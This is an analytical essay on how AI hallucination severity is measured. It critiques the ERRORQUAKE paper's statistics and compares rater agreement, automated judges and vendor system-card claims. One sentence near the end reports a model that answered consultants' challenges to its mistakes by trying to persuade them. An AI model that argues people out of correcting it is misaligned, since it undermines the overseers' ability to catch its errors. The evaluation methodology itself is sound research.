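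Here *M* is a rater's overall grade for an error, and *N*(*M* ≥ *m*) is the number of errors with a grade of at least *m*. The constant *a* depends on how many errors the model makes, and *b* sets how quickly the number falls as severity rises, with each extra point dividing it by 10<sup>*b*</sup>. If *b* is 1, errors rated 3 or higher are a tenth as common as errors rated 2 or higher. If *b* is 0.5, they are about a third as common. A lower *b* therefore means a heavier tail, with a larger share of very severe errors.

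To estimate *b*, an evaluator picks a cut-off *m*<sub>min</sub>, ignores all errors below it, and calculates the mean severity of the rest:

*b* = 0.4343 / (mean − *m*<sub>min</sub> + *δ*/2)

The number 0.4343 is log<sub>10</sub> *e*, and *δ* is the distance between neighbouring grades. Suppose the cut-off is 2.5 and the grades are 0.5 apart. If one model's errors above the cut-off have a mean severity of 2.9, its *b* is 0.4343/0.65, or about 0.67. If a second model's errors above the cut-off have a mean severity of 2.7, its *b* is 0.4343/0.45, or about 0.97. The first model has the lower *b* and therefore the heavier tail. However, the formula uses only the mean, so a model with 10 errors above the cut-off can have the same *b* as a model with 1,000.

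### What ERRORQUAKE measured

Wang asked 21 open-weight models 10,000 questions on eight subjects, including law, biology and finance. A language model wrote the questions, some of them designed to provoke confident inventions. The severity scale runs from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5, and each level has a description and three worked examples. A wrong middle name scores 1, crediting an event to the wrong person scores 3, and an invented court case scores 4.

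Two automated judges graded each answer, and no model judged its own answers. If their grades were within a point of each other, Wang took the average. Otherwise a third judge graded the answer and Wang took the median. Three human experts also graded 519 answers from 15 of the models, without seeing the models' names or the judges' grades.

Wang's main result is that 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but values of *b* whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. With the automated judges' grades alone, the number was 31. In the leading example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered about 59% of questions wrongly, but their *b* values were 0.66 and 1.12.

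The human experts also sorted errors by cause. Among errors rated 0.5 to 1, 71% were retrieval errors, in which the model recalled the wrong fact, and none were fabrications. Among errors rated 2 to 4, 14% were retrieval errors and 39% were fabrications. Wang concludes that severe errors differ from mild ones in kind as well as degree. But part of this shift follows from how the scale is defined, because only fabrications can receive its top two ratings.

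### Does the result hold up?

The formula for *b* gives a stable answer only if severity follows an exponential distribution, meaning that the number of errors falls at the same rate all the way up the scale. When Wang compared five types of distribution, the exponential fitted best for only 4 of the 21 models. For the others, *b* can depend heavily on the cut-off, and Wang's procedure gives different cut-offs for different models, such as 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.5 for Ministral-14B in the appendix.

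The next table compares these two models at the same cut-offs. The counts, and the values of *b* that Wang did not publish, are calculated from the rates in the paper's appendix, which are based on about 4,000 questions per model. DeepSeek's first value is calculated on the assumption that its cut-off was also 0.5 on those questions.

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| *b*, cut-off 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
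| *b*, cut-off 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| *b*, cut-off 2.5 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Errors rated 2.5 or higher | 44 | 73 |
| Errors rated 3 or higher | 17 | 17 |
| Errors rated 3.5 or higher | 2 | 3 |

The published gap of 0.47 is between DeepSeek's value in the first row and Ministral's in the third. With a common cut-off of 0.5, Ministral has the heavier tail. At 1.5 the models are level, and at 2.5 DeepSeek has the heavier tail by 0.19. The standard error of *b* is roughly *b*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of errors above the cut-off, so a gap of 0.19 could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek also did not make a larger number of severe errors than Ministral at any of the three levels in the table, although its errors are supposedly the more dangerous.

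Wang attributes the headline result to human ratings, but the *b* values in the leading example are identical to those in an appendix table of automated judges' grades. DeepSeek's 0.66 is also outside the range that Wang gives for human ratings, 0.72 to 1.27. And 15 models make only 105 pairs, so the 519-answer study can't have produced a result about 210 pairs. Wang mentions human scores for 186,521 answers, but the appendix cited for them describes only automated judging. Until Wang explains where those scores came from, 31 pairs is the safer figure. Even that figure depends on the method. With one cut-off for every model, the number of pairs is 22 at 1.5, 38 at 2, 27 at 2.5 and 2 at 3.

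The claim that larger models have heavier tails is weaker still. Across 14 models, Wang found a correlation of −0.56 between size and *b*, but the correlation is negative only when the cut-off varies between models. With a common cut-off of 0.5 or 1.5, it is about +0.8, which would mean that larger models have lighter tails. Wang attributes the difference to large models making relatively few moderate errors but relatively many catastrophic ones, which only a high cut-off reveals. But the appendix figures still give positive correlations at higher common cut-offs, about +0.7 at 2.5 and +0.3 at 3.

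The positive correlations may be no more reliable. The second judge failed on many of the small models' answers, and for one of them, Phi-3.5-mini, only 95 of 4,000 answers got two grades. An average of two grades tends to be less extreme than a single grade, so the small models may look worse only because fewer judges graded them.

The paper also reports that several of Wang's own checks failed. When the nine severity levels were merged into five, the ranking of models by *b* had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original ranking. This is a problem because raters in a pilot reliably distinguished only six levels. The main preregistered prediction was that errors on easy questions would predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The correlation was 0.44, below the required 0.75, and the formula predicted far too few severe errors for 17 of the 21 models.

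The automated judges were another weakness. A single judge's reliability was 0.37, on a scale from 0 (grades reflect only the judges and chance) to 1 (grades reflect only real differences between answers). A human expert audited 340 answers that judges had graded 2 and thought a third deserved 0 or 0.5. For example, a judge might penalise an answer for calling a ruler "emperor" when the reference answer said "king".

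Some of the paper's references are wrong too. It credits Matthew Dahl and three colleagues with a legal benchmark called DAHL, but *DAHL* (2024) is a biomedical benchmark, and those four researchers wrote *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024). Wang also cites a paper on the severity of hallucinations by "Pardis Asgari" that appears not to exist. Readers should look up the paper's other sources before relying on what it says about them.

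### What survives

Even so, a model's error rate does not limit how severe its errors are, as models C and D illustrate. Wang presents this arithmetic point as a theorem, but the proof just fixes the error rate and varies the severity.

Simple counts provide better evidence than *b* that real models differ in this way. On the full set of questions, Ministral-14B had an error rate of 59% and Qwen3-Next-80B 61%, but Ministral made 231 errors rated 2.5 or higher and Qwen made 106. Their *b* values, 0.99 and 0.94, are nearly the same and would suggest that Ministral was slightly safer. Among all pairs of models with similar error rates, Wang found 58 that differed significantly in how often they made errors rated 3 or higher. These counts still depend on the automated judges. The tests also included no proprietary frontier model, so the counts provide little evidence about the strongest systems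 of late 2026.

### How well do people agree?

Wang's human experts agreed much better than the automated judges did, with a reliability of 0.66 for a single rater. Averaging several raters improves reliability. If a single rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of an average of *k* raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

which gives 0.85 for Wang's three experts.

Experts who rate harm often agree far less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists graded 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. They had practised using the scale together for 90 minutes and did not know which model had written each answer. Their ratings of the severity of potential harm had a reliability of 0.19 for a single psychiatrist and 0.41 for the average of all three. By the formula above, an evaluator would need about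 18 psychiatrists to reach 0.8. These figures depend partly on which answers were rated, because harm ratings that bunch near one end of a scale leave little real variation to detect.

Averaging works best when disagreements are random, and these were not. One psychiatrist thought an answer should explicitly remind the user that they were talking to an AI, and so rated 92% of the answers 2 out of 5 on stating the model's limits. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues argue that an average of such ratings represents nobody's judgement. An evaluator can add a rule about reminders to the rubric (the grading instructions). The raters would then agree more often, but only because the evaluator had decided the question for them.

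Some other studies suggest that people agree better on what a text contains than on the harm it could do. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026), two annotators rated the unsupported content in 6,640 texts from 0 to 4 and were within one point of each other 91% of the time. In *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026), two physicians checked questions about battlefield first aid, and their agreement was 0.80 on whether labels were correct but 0.27 on how severe the errors were. To judge harm, raters have to imagine who will read the text and what that person will do next, and they may imagine different situations.

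Raw percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two raters each call 5 of 100 errors grave but agree on only one of them. They still give the same label to 92 of the errors, because they agree that 91 are not grave. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16.

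Different measures of annotator agreement can lead to opposite conclusions. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test of Persian idioms and proverbs, reports that annotators agreed less about stronger models, whose errors were subtler. In one task, they gave the same label to 94% of answers from a Qwen model and 91.5% of those from GPT-4.1. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was higher for GPT-4.1 (0.84) than for Qwen (0.58).

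### What to do when raters disagree

Replacing the strictest and most lenient raters may not reduce disagreement much. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether chatbot answers met particular medical criteria. Consistent differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation, while 81.8% was specific to the case. The three psychiatrists showed a different pattern, so evaluators need to check whether their own raters disagree because some are consistently stricter or because of the particular cases.

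Researchers also need a rule for combining several ratings into one. *First, do NOHARM* had three physicians rate each possible medical action independently and counted an action as severe only if all three agreed. This reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers. If each physician independently recognises a severe error 80% of the time, requiring all three to agree would catch only 51% of severe errors, while requiring a majority would catch 90%.

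*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate procedure to rate decisions by medical AI systems. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated each decision, and the researchers took the median unless the ratings were far apart, in which case a senior physician decided. Senior physicians also reviewed a random 10% of the other decisions to test whether the right cases were reaching them. This procedure makes clear whose judgement the final ratings reflect, but it doesn't remove the underlying disagreement. When ten annotators rated the same 50 errors in a pilot, their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was only 0.16.

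### Involving experts early

Agreement among raters is of little use if the measure they apply is poor. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) tested 12 automated measures on answers to 64 questions about voting and medicine. The answers came from a political consultant, a physician and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The physician's combined hallucination score was considerably worse than the model's.

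By the score's measure, the physician's answers contained about three times as many factual claims as the model's, and they cited no sources. When asked what he would cite if he had to, the physician said "med school". The score penalised the way doctors ordinarily talk to patients. On the voting questions, the human's answers scored better than the model's, and the consultant had helped write both the questions and the answers.

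Norman and colleagues conclude that experts should help design a benchmark from the start. They also want benchmarks to be repeatable, so that developers can test models privately before submitting them to a public ranking, and open, so that others can check the questions, code and scores. The case study only weakly supports involving experts early, since it used one physician and an old model. Its medical result may only mean that counting claims is a bad way to detect false ones. A drawback of openness is that developers can train models on published questions. One compromise is to publish the rubric, the code and a sample of questions, and keep the rest private.

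### Auditing automated judges

Few evaluators can afford to have experts grade thousands of answers, so most severity distributions will still depend on automated judges. On simple questions, these judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software design, two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of yes-or-no criteria, and a single automated judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9%. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a jury of models agreed more closely with the original expert panels than a second human panel did, although the second panel re-scored only 30 cases.

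Harm is harder to rate for automated judges as well as for people. The judge that Chen, Jiang and colleagues used agreed moderately well with physicians on whether a final diagnosis was acceptable (a kappa of 0.54), but poorly on whether a decision was potentially unsafe (0.21). It classified 50% of decisions as unsafe, compared with 23.5% based on the physicians' ratings. Physicians gave a lower severity rating to 71% of the decisions that the judge had rated severe.

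A judge can grade consistently and still be wrong. The judge in *HALAS* graded each hallucination five times, and its grades were consistent (kappa above 0.79), but this doesn't show whether people would agree with them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an experiment in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings. It also lists other known faults, including judges' tendency to favour their own writing. Wang's rule against self-judging helps with that, though a judge may also prefer text that resembles its own.

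The format of the rating task also affects reliability. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared judges that gave marks out of five with judges that only picked a category of error, which the researchers converted into a score using a fixed table. In 48 comparisons with human ratings, the errors of one five-point judge consistently favoured the wrong side 29 times, compared with 4 times for the category version. Severity evaluations could similarly ask a judge whether an answer invents a source or changes a dose, then use a published table to assign the grade.

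If people grade a sample of the same answers, an evaluator can correct a judge's overall rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. Applied to grave errors, it is

true rate = (flagged rate − *F*) / (*H* − *F*),

where *H* is the judge's hit rate and *F* its false-alarm rate. If a judge flags 7% of answers, catches 90% of grave errors and wrongly flags 5% of other answers, the true rate is about 2.4%. The method treats the human grades as correct, which is a strong assumption when experts disagree about harm.

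The corrected figure also has a margin of error, which depends on how many answers people graded. Wang reports that in a pilot, judges caught 100% of the errors that a human had rated 2.5 or higher. The pilot's other figures imply only two such errors among 100 answers. A judge that caught a quarter of severe errors would catch both about 6% of the time.

A correction can fail if the graded sample differs from the answers being measured. The pilot's judges wrongly gave 9% of the less severe answers a grade of 2.5 or higher. In the main test, judges gave such a grade to only 1.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers, so the formula would produce a negative number of severe errors. Either the pilot must have had a different mix of answers, or its judges must have behaved differently. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a correction calculated on one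 model will work for another, and advises evaluators to report the judge's hit and false-alarm rates with confidence intervals.

### How many answers are enough?

Even perfect raters can't measure grave errors that never appear in the sample. If a model makes grave errors at a rate *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if no events occur in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the *rule of three*, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned to include 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, the researchers could have been 95% confident that the true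 rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

| Answers checked, with no grave error | Upper limit for the true rate | Grave errors possible in 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

One of Wang's appendix tables lists a rate of zero per million questions for errors rated 4 in severity, for both DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B. With about 4,000 questions per model, the rule shows that this result is consistent with a true rate as high as 750 per million.

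The upper limit isn't an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an event nobody has seen in a trial look more common than it is. The limit can also be too low if the test questions are easier than the questions people really ask, or if the checkers miss grave errors. If they catch only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*.

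Comparing two models takes far more data. Suppose one makes a grave error in 1 answer per 1,000 and the other in 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 23,500 answers from each model. Testing mainly risky questions, such as those about drug doses, requires fewer answers, but the evaluator then has to weight the results by how often users ask each kind of question. Chen, Jiang and colleagues did something similar with human ratings. They had annotators examine a larger share of the cases that the judge had marked as harmful, then used the known sampling rates to estimate the results for all cases.

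## How measures disagree about progress from one model generation to the next

With enough answers and reliable graders, an evaluator can show that a new model behaves differently from the one it replaces, but not always that it is better. A newer model usually has more factual knowledge. It may also answer more questions, write longer responses or cite more sources, and these changes in behavior can improve one measure while making another worse.

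### More answers, right and wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card (a document in which a developer describes a model and reports its own safety tests) for two new models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI compared them with an earlier model, o1, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal set of questions about people. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Test and model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
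|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

On PersonQA, o3 got more answers right than o1 but also hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones, but called for more research into the cause.

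The figures fit that explanation if the hallucination rate is a share of all questions. The card doesn't define the denominator, but each model's accuracy and hallucination rate on SimpleQA add up to between 91% and 100%, as they would if the model declined the remaining questions. On this reading, o1 declined about 37 of every 100 PersonQA questions, and o3 only 8. With 29 more answers than o1, o3 got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Among the questions each model answered, o3 was wrong 36% of the time and o1 25%, so a user had more reason to doubt any given answer from o3.

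Whether o3 improved on o1 depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If each wrong answer cancels out a correct one, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26. o3 scores higher only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.7 of the credit a correct one earns. o4-mini did worse than o1 whatever the penalty, since it was less accurate and hallucinated three times as often. OpenAI expected this, because smaller models know less about the world.

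The press treated both models as evidence of decline. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* described o4-mini's 48% hallucination rate as "almost half the time", although OpenAI had chosen tests designed to provoke hallucinations. In his blog entry *21st April 2025*, Willison (2025) found the change interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. He also noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA.

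*OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) reports that the older GPT-4o had a PersonQA hallucination rate of 30%, close to o3's, and that GPT-4.5 had 19%. The comparison with o1 therefore also made the rise look like a new trend. When summarizing about 1,000 documents, GPT-4o had a rate of 1.5% and GPT-4.5 had 1.2%, according to the same article. That test gives the model the facts it needs, whereas PersonQA depends on what the model remembers.

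On a different task, o3 does better than much newer models. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against a reference world that the evaluators control. On its hardest settings, o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate, 15.5%, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, both in their reasoning modes. The gaps are small, and *HalluWorld* selected those settings because at least five models did badly on them. Even so, o3's PersonQA results evidently don't reflect a general tendency to hallucinate.

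### What later system cards count

OpenAI has since reported several other measures, which count different things on different material.

| Model | What the measure counts | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Apparently questions | PersonQA | 33%, against 16% for o1 |
| GPT-5 models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o, without browsing | Claims | LongFact-Concepts and FActScore | 0.8–5.9% and 3.7–37.7%, depending on the model |
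| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claims, and responses with a major error | Prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations | 0.8% of claims, 5.8% of responses |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Claims | Prompts about medicine, law and finance | 52.5% fewer than GPT-5.3 Instant |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Hallucination rate", with few details | Internal test | 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The second row comes from an OpenAI chart of results for seven models on tests of long answers. LongFact tests answers about concepts and objects, and FActScore tests biographies. The highest rate on FActScore is more than six times the highest on LongFact-Concepts, so a developer that switched from FActScore to LongFact-Concepts could appear to have made great progress without changing its model.

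The size of the reported improvement depends on the unit counted, even within one announcement. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, a reduction of 26%. The number of responses with at least one major error fell by 44%, but this measure excludes minor errors and counts a response with five major errors the same as a response with one.

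The choice of predecessor can have a similar effect. Aigazine reports these results from the GPT-5.2 card:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine says GPT-5.2 reduces hallucinations by roughly 30% to 40%. The share of responses with a major error fell by 34% from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.1 had been worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so the improvement since GPT-5 is only 21%.

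For GPT-5.5 Instant, Claimer's *Public evidence library* also lists a 37.3% reduction in inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for a factual error. If an older model made those errors, the test is biased towards any replacement. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 40 that both get wrong. On the 100 questions that the older model got wrong, the newer one would make 60% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate. A fair test would also include a random sample of conversations that nobody had flagged.

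OpenAI changed the rate it reported for GPT-6 Astra during the model's launch. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) found from archived copies of the announcement that OpenAI first gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then changed these to 2% and 9.4%, and later restored the original figures. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's in the original figures and 79% lower in the changed ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the set-up and the run.

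A variation of two points hardly matters when the rate is 50%, but it is about half of a rate of 4.2%. Sampling error could add to that variation. With 500 test items, a measured rate of 4.2% would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points, and with 5,000 items, about 0.6 points. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of items, so readers can't work out which margin is closer to the real one.

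Combining figures from successive system cards into a trend is also risky. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its results for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch. To measure a trend, an evaluator has to run old and new models on the same questions with the same grader.

Anthropic reports hallucinations together with other measures of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, includes expressing appropriate uncertainty instead of guessing in its definition of honesty. It reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure. These results show progress among Anthropic's models, but not how they compare with OpenAI's.

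Outside tests of the newest models also have no single winner. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent of the three on Google's test of questions that people find easy.

### Sources that don't exist and sources that don't support the claim

The clearest progress is on invented references. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released from July 2024 to September 2026. One of those findings was from 2023, when Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other models still invented them. Turner (2026),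 in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate for the leading models as "at or approaching zero".

Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" when the trend across their models has fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect. By this rule, 44% of the findings had expired, including the one on fake citations. A problem can persist after the finding expires. If the effect is simply the share of citations that are fake, a rate of 11% would be low enough. The findings on invented package names and hallucinations in niche subjects had only weakened, with more than a fifth of the original effect remaining.

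A model can stop inventing sources and still misreport what real ones say. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests for both problems. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question, making three rounds in total. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

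An automated judge takes up to five claims from each response on law, research or medicine, finds the source cited for each and reads its full text where possible, including PDFs. The judge checks whether the source exists and the model gave its details correctly, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In programming, the judge marks a whole response as hallucinated if the response invents a package, function or installation command. The overall score averages the four subjects, so it mixes three per-claim rates with one per-response rate.

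On HalluHard without web search, the overall hallucination rate was 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 61.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 71.8% for GPT-5. These models are now several versions old. The rates are far above those in OpenAI's system cards, where GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong. HalluHard's questions are about obscure subjects, and any claim that its citation doesn't support counts as hallucinated, even if the claim is true.

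The following results are for research questions, where half of the questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the bad references from both models. It did much less to make GPT-5.2's claims match their sources. A user who only clicked on the links would find that nearly all of them worked and might wrongly conclude that the text was reliable. The first column counts real papers cited with the wrong details as well as invented sources.

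Both HalluHard and the Stanford study by Queen and Zou show that models are improving. In HalluHard, GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than GPT-5, both with and without extended reasoning. The studies differ on how much hallucination remains, partly because Queen and Zou tested newer models and partly because their citation test is easier to pass. Fan and colleagues also found that models abstained more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about obscure real ones. They suggest that an obscure paper appears in a model's training data just enough to make the model guess.

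### How much does search help?

With search, models can answer nearly all short questions correctly. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the reference answers may be wrong. Search also seems to help with biographies. In OpenAI's chart of results with browsing, all five models had FActScore error rates of 5.7% or less, whereas rates without browsing went as high as 37.7%.

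In HalluHard, search lowered the average hallucination rate from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, which reversed their order. But the rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Claude on programming.

The search tools may cause part of the remaining problem. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open but the models couldn't open from their search results. A model may therefore have cited a paper after reading only a short extract. The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with people 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Errors of that size are too small to account for a rate of 30%, but they make small differences between models doubtful.

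Measures also disagreed about the effect of more reasoning. On legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell from 46.2% at low effort to 44.8% at high effort, but the number of hallucinated claims rose from about 547 to 651 because the model, like o3, said more, giving the judge 1,454 claims to check instead of 1,184. GPT-5.2 also made more claims with more reasoning, but its rate fell so far, from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at high effort, that the number of hallucinated claims fell too.

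### Do errors multiply faster in larger models?

In HalluHard's legal, medical and research conversations, models tended to hallucinate more often as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response appeared again later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. In programming conversations, models hallucinated less often over time, perhaps because users' requests became narrower.

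In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (July 2026), Chakrabarti claims that this tendency grows with model size. He tested 11 open-weight models from three families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote long answers to questions from three test sets, one of which draws on real chatbot conversations. Chakrabarti then estimated the share of claims that lacked support at the start of a response and the relative increase in that share by the end.

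The next table gives the smallest and largest Qwen3 models' results on LongFact++. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims at the start | 63.0% | 11.1% |
| Relative increase by the end | 13.9% | 152.8% |
| Unsupported claims at the end | 72% | 28% |
| Increase in percentage points | 9 | 17 |

The larger model makes fewer errors throughout a response, although Chakrabarti concludes that "bigger language models are less reliable". Its error rate does rise faster as the response goes on, even in percentage points, so someone with time to check only part of a long response should pay particular attention to the end.

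The relative increase exaggerates the difference, because a model that starts badly has little room to get worse. On FActScore, 90.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's claims were unsupported at the start, so its relative increase could not have exceeded 11%. Qwen3-32B rose from 13.8% to about 45%, an increase of 229.6%. The paper's headline figure, a growth of up to 39 times in this kind of degradation, matches a comparison between these two models.

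A second measure has the same weakness. Chakrabarti divided the probability of an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim by its probability after a supported one. This ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model, but the probability after a supported claim fell from 74% to 29%. Multiplying the two shows that the probability after an unsupported claim also fell, from about 80% to 50%. The larger model was therefore less likely to follow one unsupported claim with another, although the first raised its risk by more.

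Some subjects are harder than others, which could make errors cluster without one causing the next. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti repeated the comparison within responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. An intervention provides stronger evidence. As each model wrote, a stronger model estimated the probability of each possible next word. Where the two models' probabilities differed greatly, Chakrabarti adjusted the first model's probabilities to reduce the spread of the differences while keeping the average difference the same. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74% in six models.

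That result makes it more likely that early errors cause later ones. However, the adjustment used the stronger model's estimates, so some of the benefit may have come from that model's knowledge, even though the average was held fixed. The largest model tested is also small by the standards of late 2026, so the trend may not hold for systems such as Claude Fable 5.2, just as the supposed link between size and severe errors in *ERRORQUAKE* did not hold at every cut-off.

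### Rarer but more confident?

A popular view is that newer models make fewer errors but state them more confidently. The May 2026 Axios article *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* argues that convincing errors cause the harm, since obvious ones are easy to catch. It adds that people might stop checking if models become accurate enough.

There is plenty of evidence for the first half of the claim. Invented citations have become rare, and GPT-5.2 makes fewer errors than GPT-5 on two quite different tests. Supporting the second half would require comparing how confident older and newer models are when they are wrong, and Axios doesn't cite such a comparison. Its examples are good reasons to worry about how people use models, but they don't show a change over time. Medical students who revised AI-drafted notes generally kept up their quality, although the drafts often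 omitted details. When consultants challenged a model's mistakes, it responded by trying to persuade them. Another study found that service workers failed to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

The limited evidence on whether newer models decline more questions is mixed. o3 declined fewer PersonQA questions than o1, if the questions counted as neither correct nor hallucinated in OpenAI's table were declined, but the later GPT-5-mini declined about half of SimpleQA questions. Zhou and colleagues found that newer models avoid fewer questions, but they only studied models up to 2023.

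Chakrabarti's data include a more direct measure of confidence, called *semantic entropy*, which is low when a model gives answers with the same meaning each time it is asked. Between the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the 8-billion-parameter one, average semantic entropy fell from 0.365 to 0.255 for the first unsupported claim in a run of errors, and from 0.264 to 0.167 for the unsupported claims that followed. Larger models were more consistent in their errors, and all the models were more consistent after a first mistake. But the larger models may have been more consistent about true claims too, and a reader who sees only one answer can't observe semantic entropy.

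Even if confident errors make up a growing share of all errors, their number may be falling, as happened with believable errors in Dasu and colleagues' tests of models that write code. Users would then see fewer confident errors, unless they asked many more questions.

### Counting cases of harm

Some writers judge progress by public failures, and the best-known are court filings that cite invented cases. In *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, Hetzscholdt (2026) puts the number of court cases with sanctions at over 2,000 as of October 2026. This seems to contradict the finding that new models almost never invent references.

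But the number of recorded cases is a product of several things:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share the lawyer misses × share that someone detects and records

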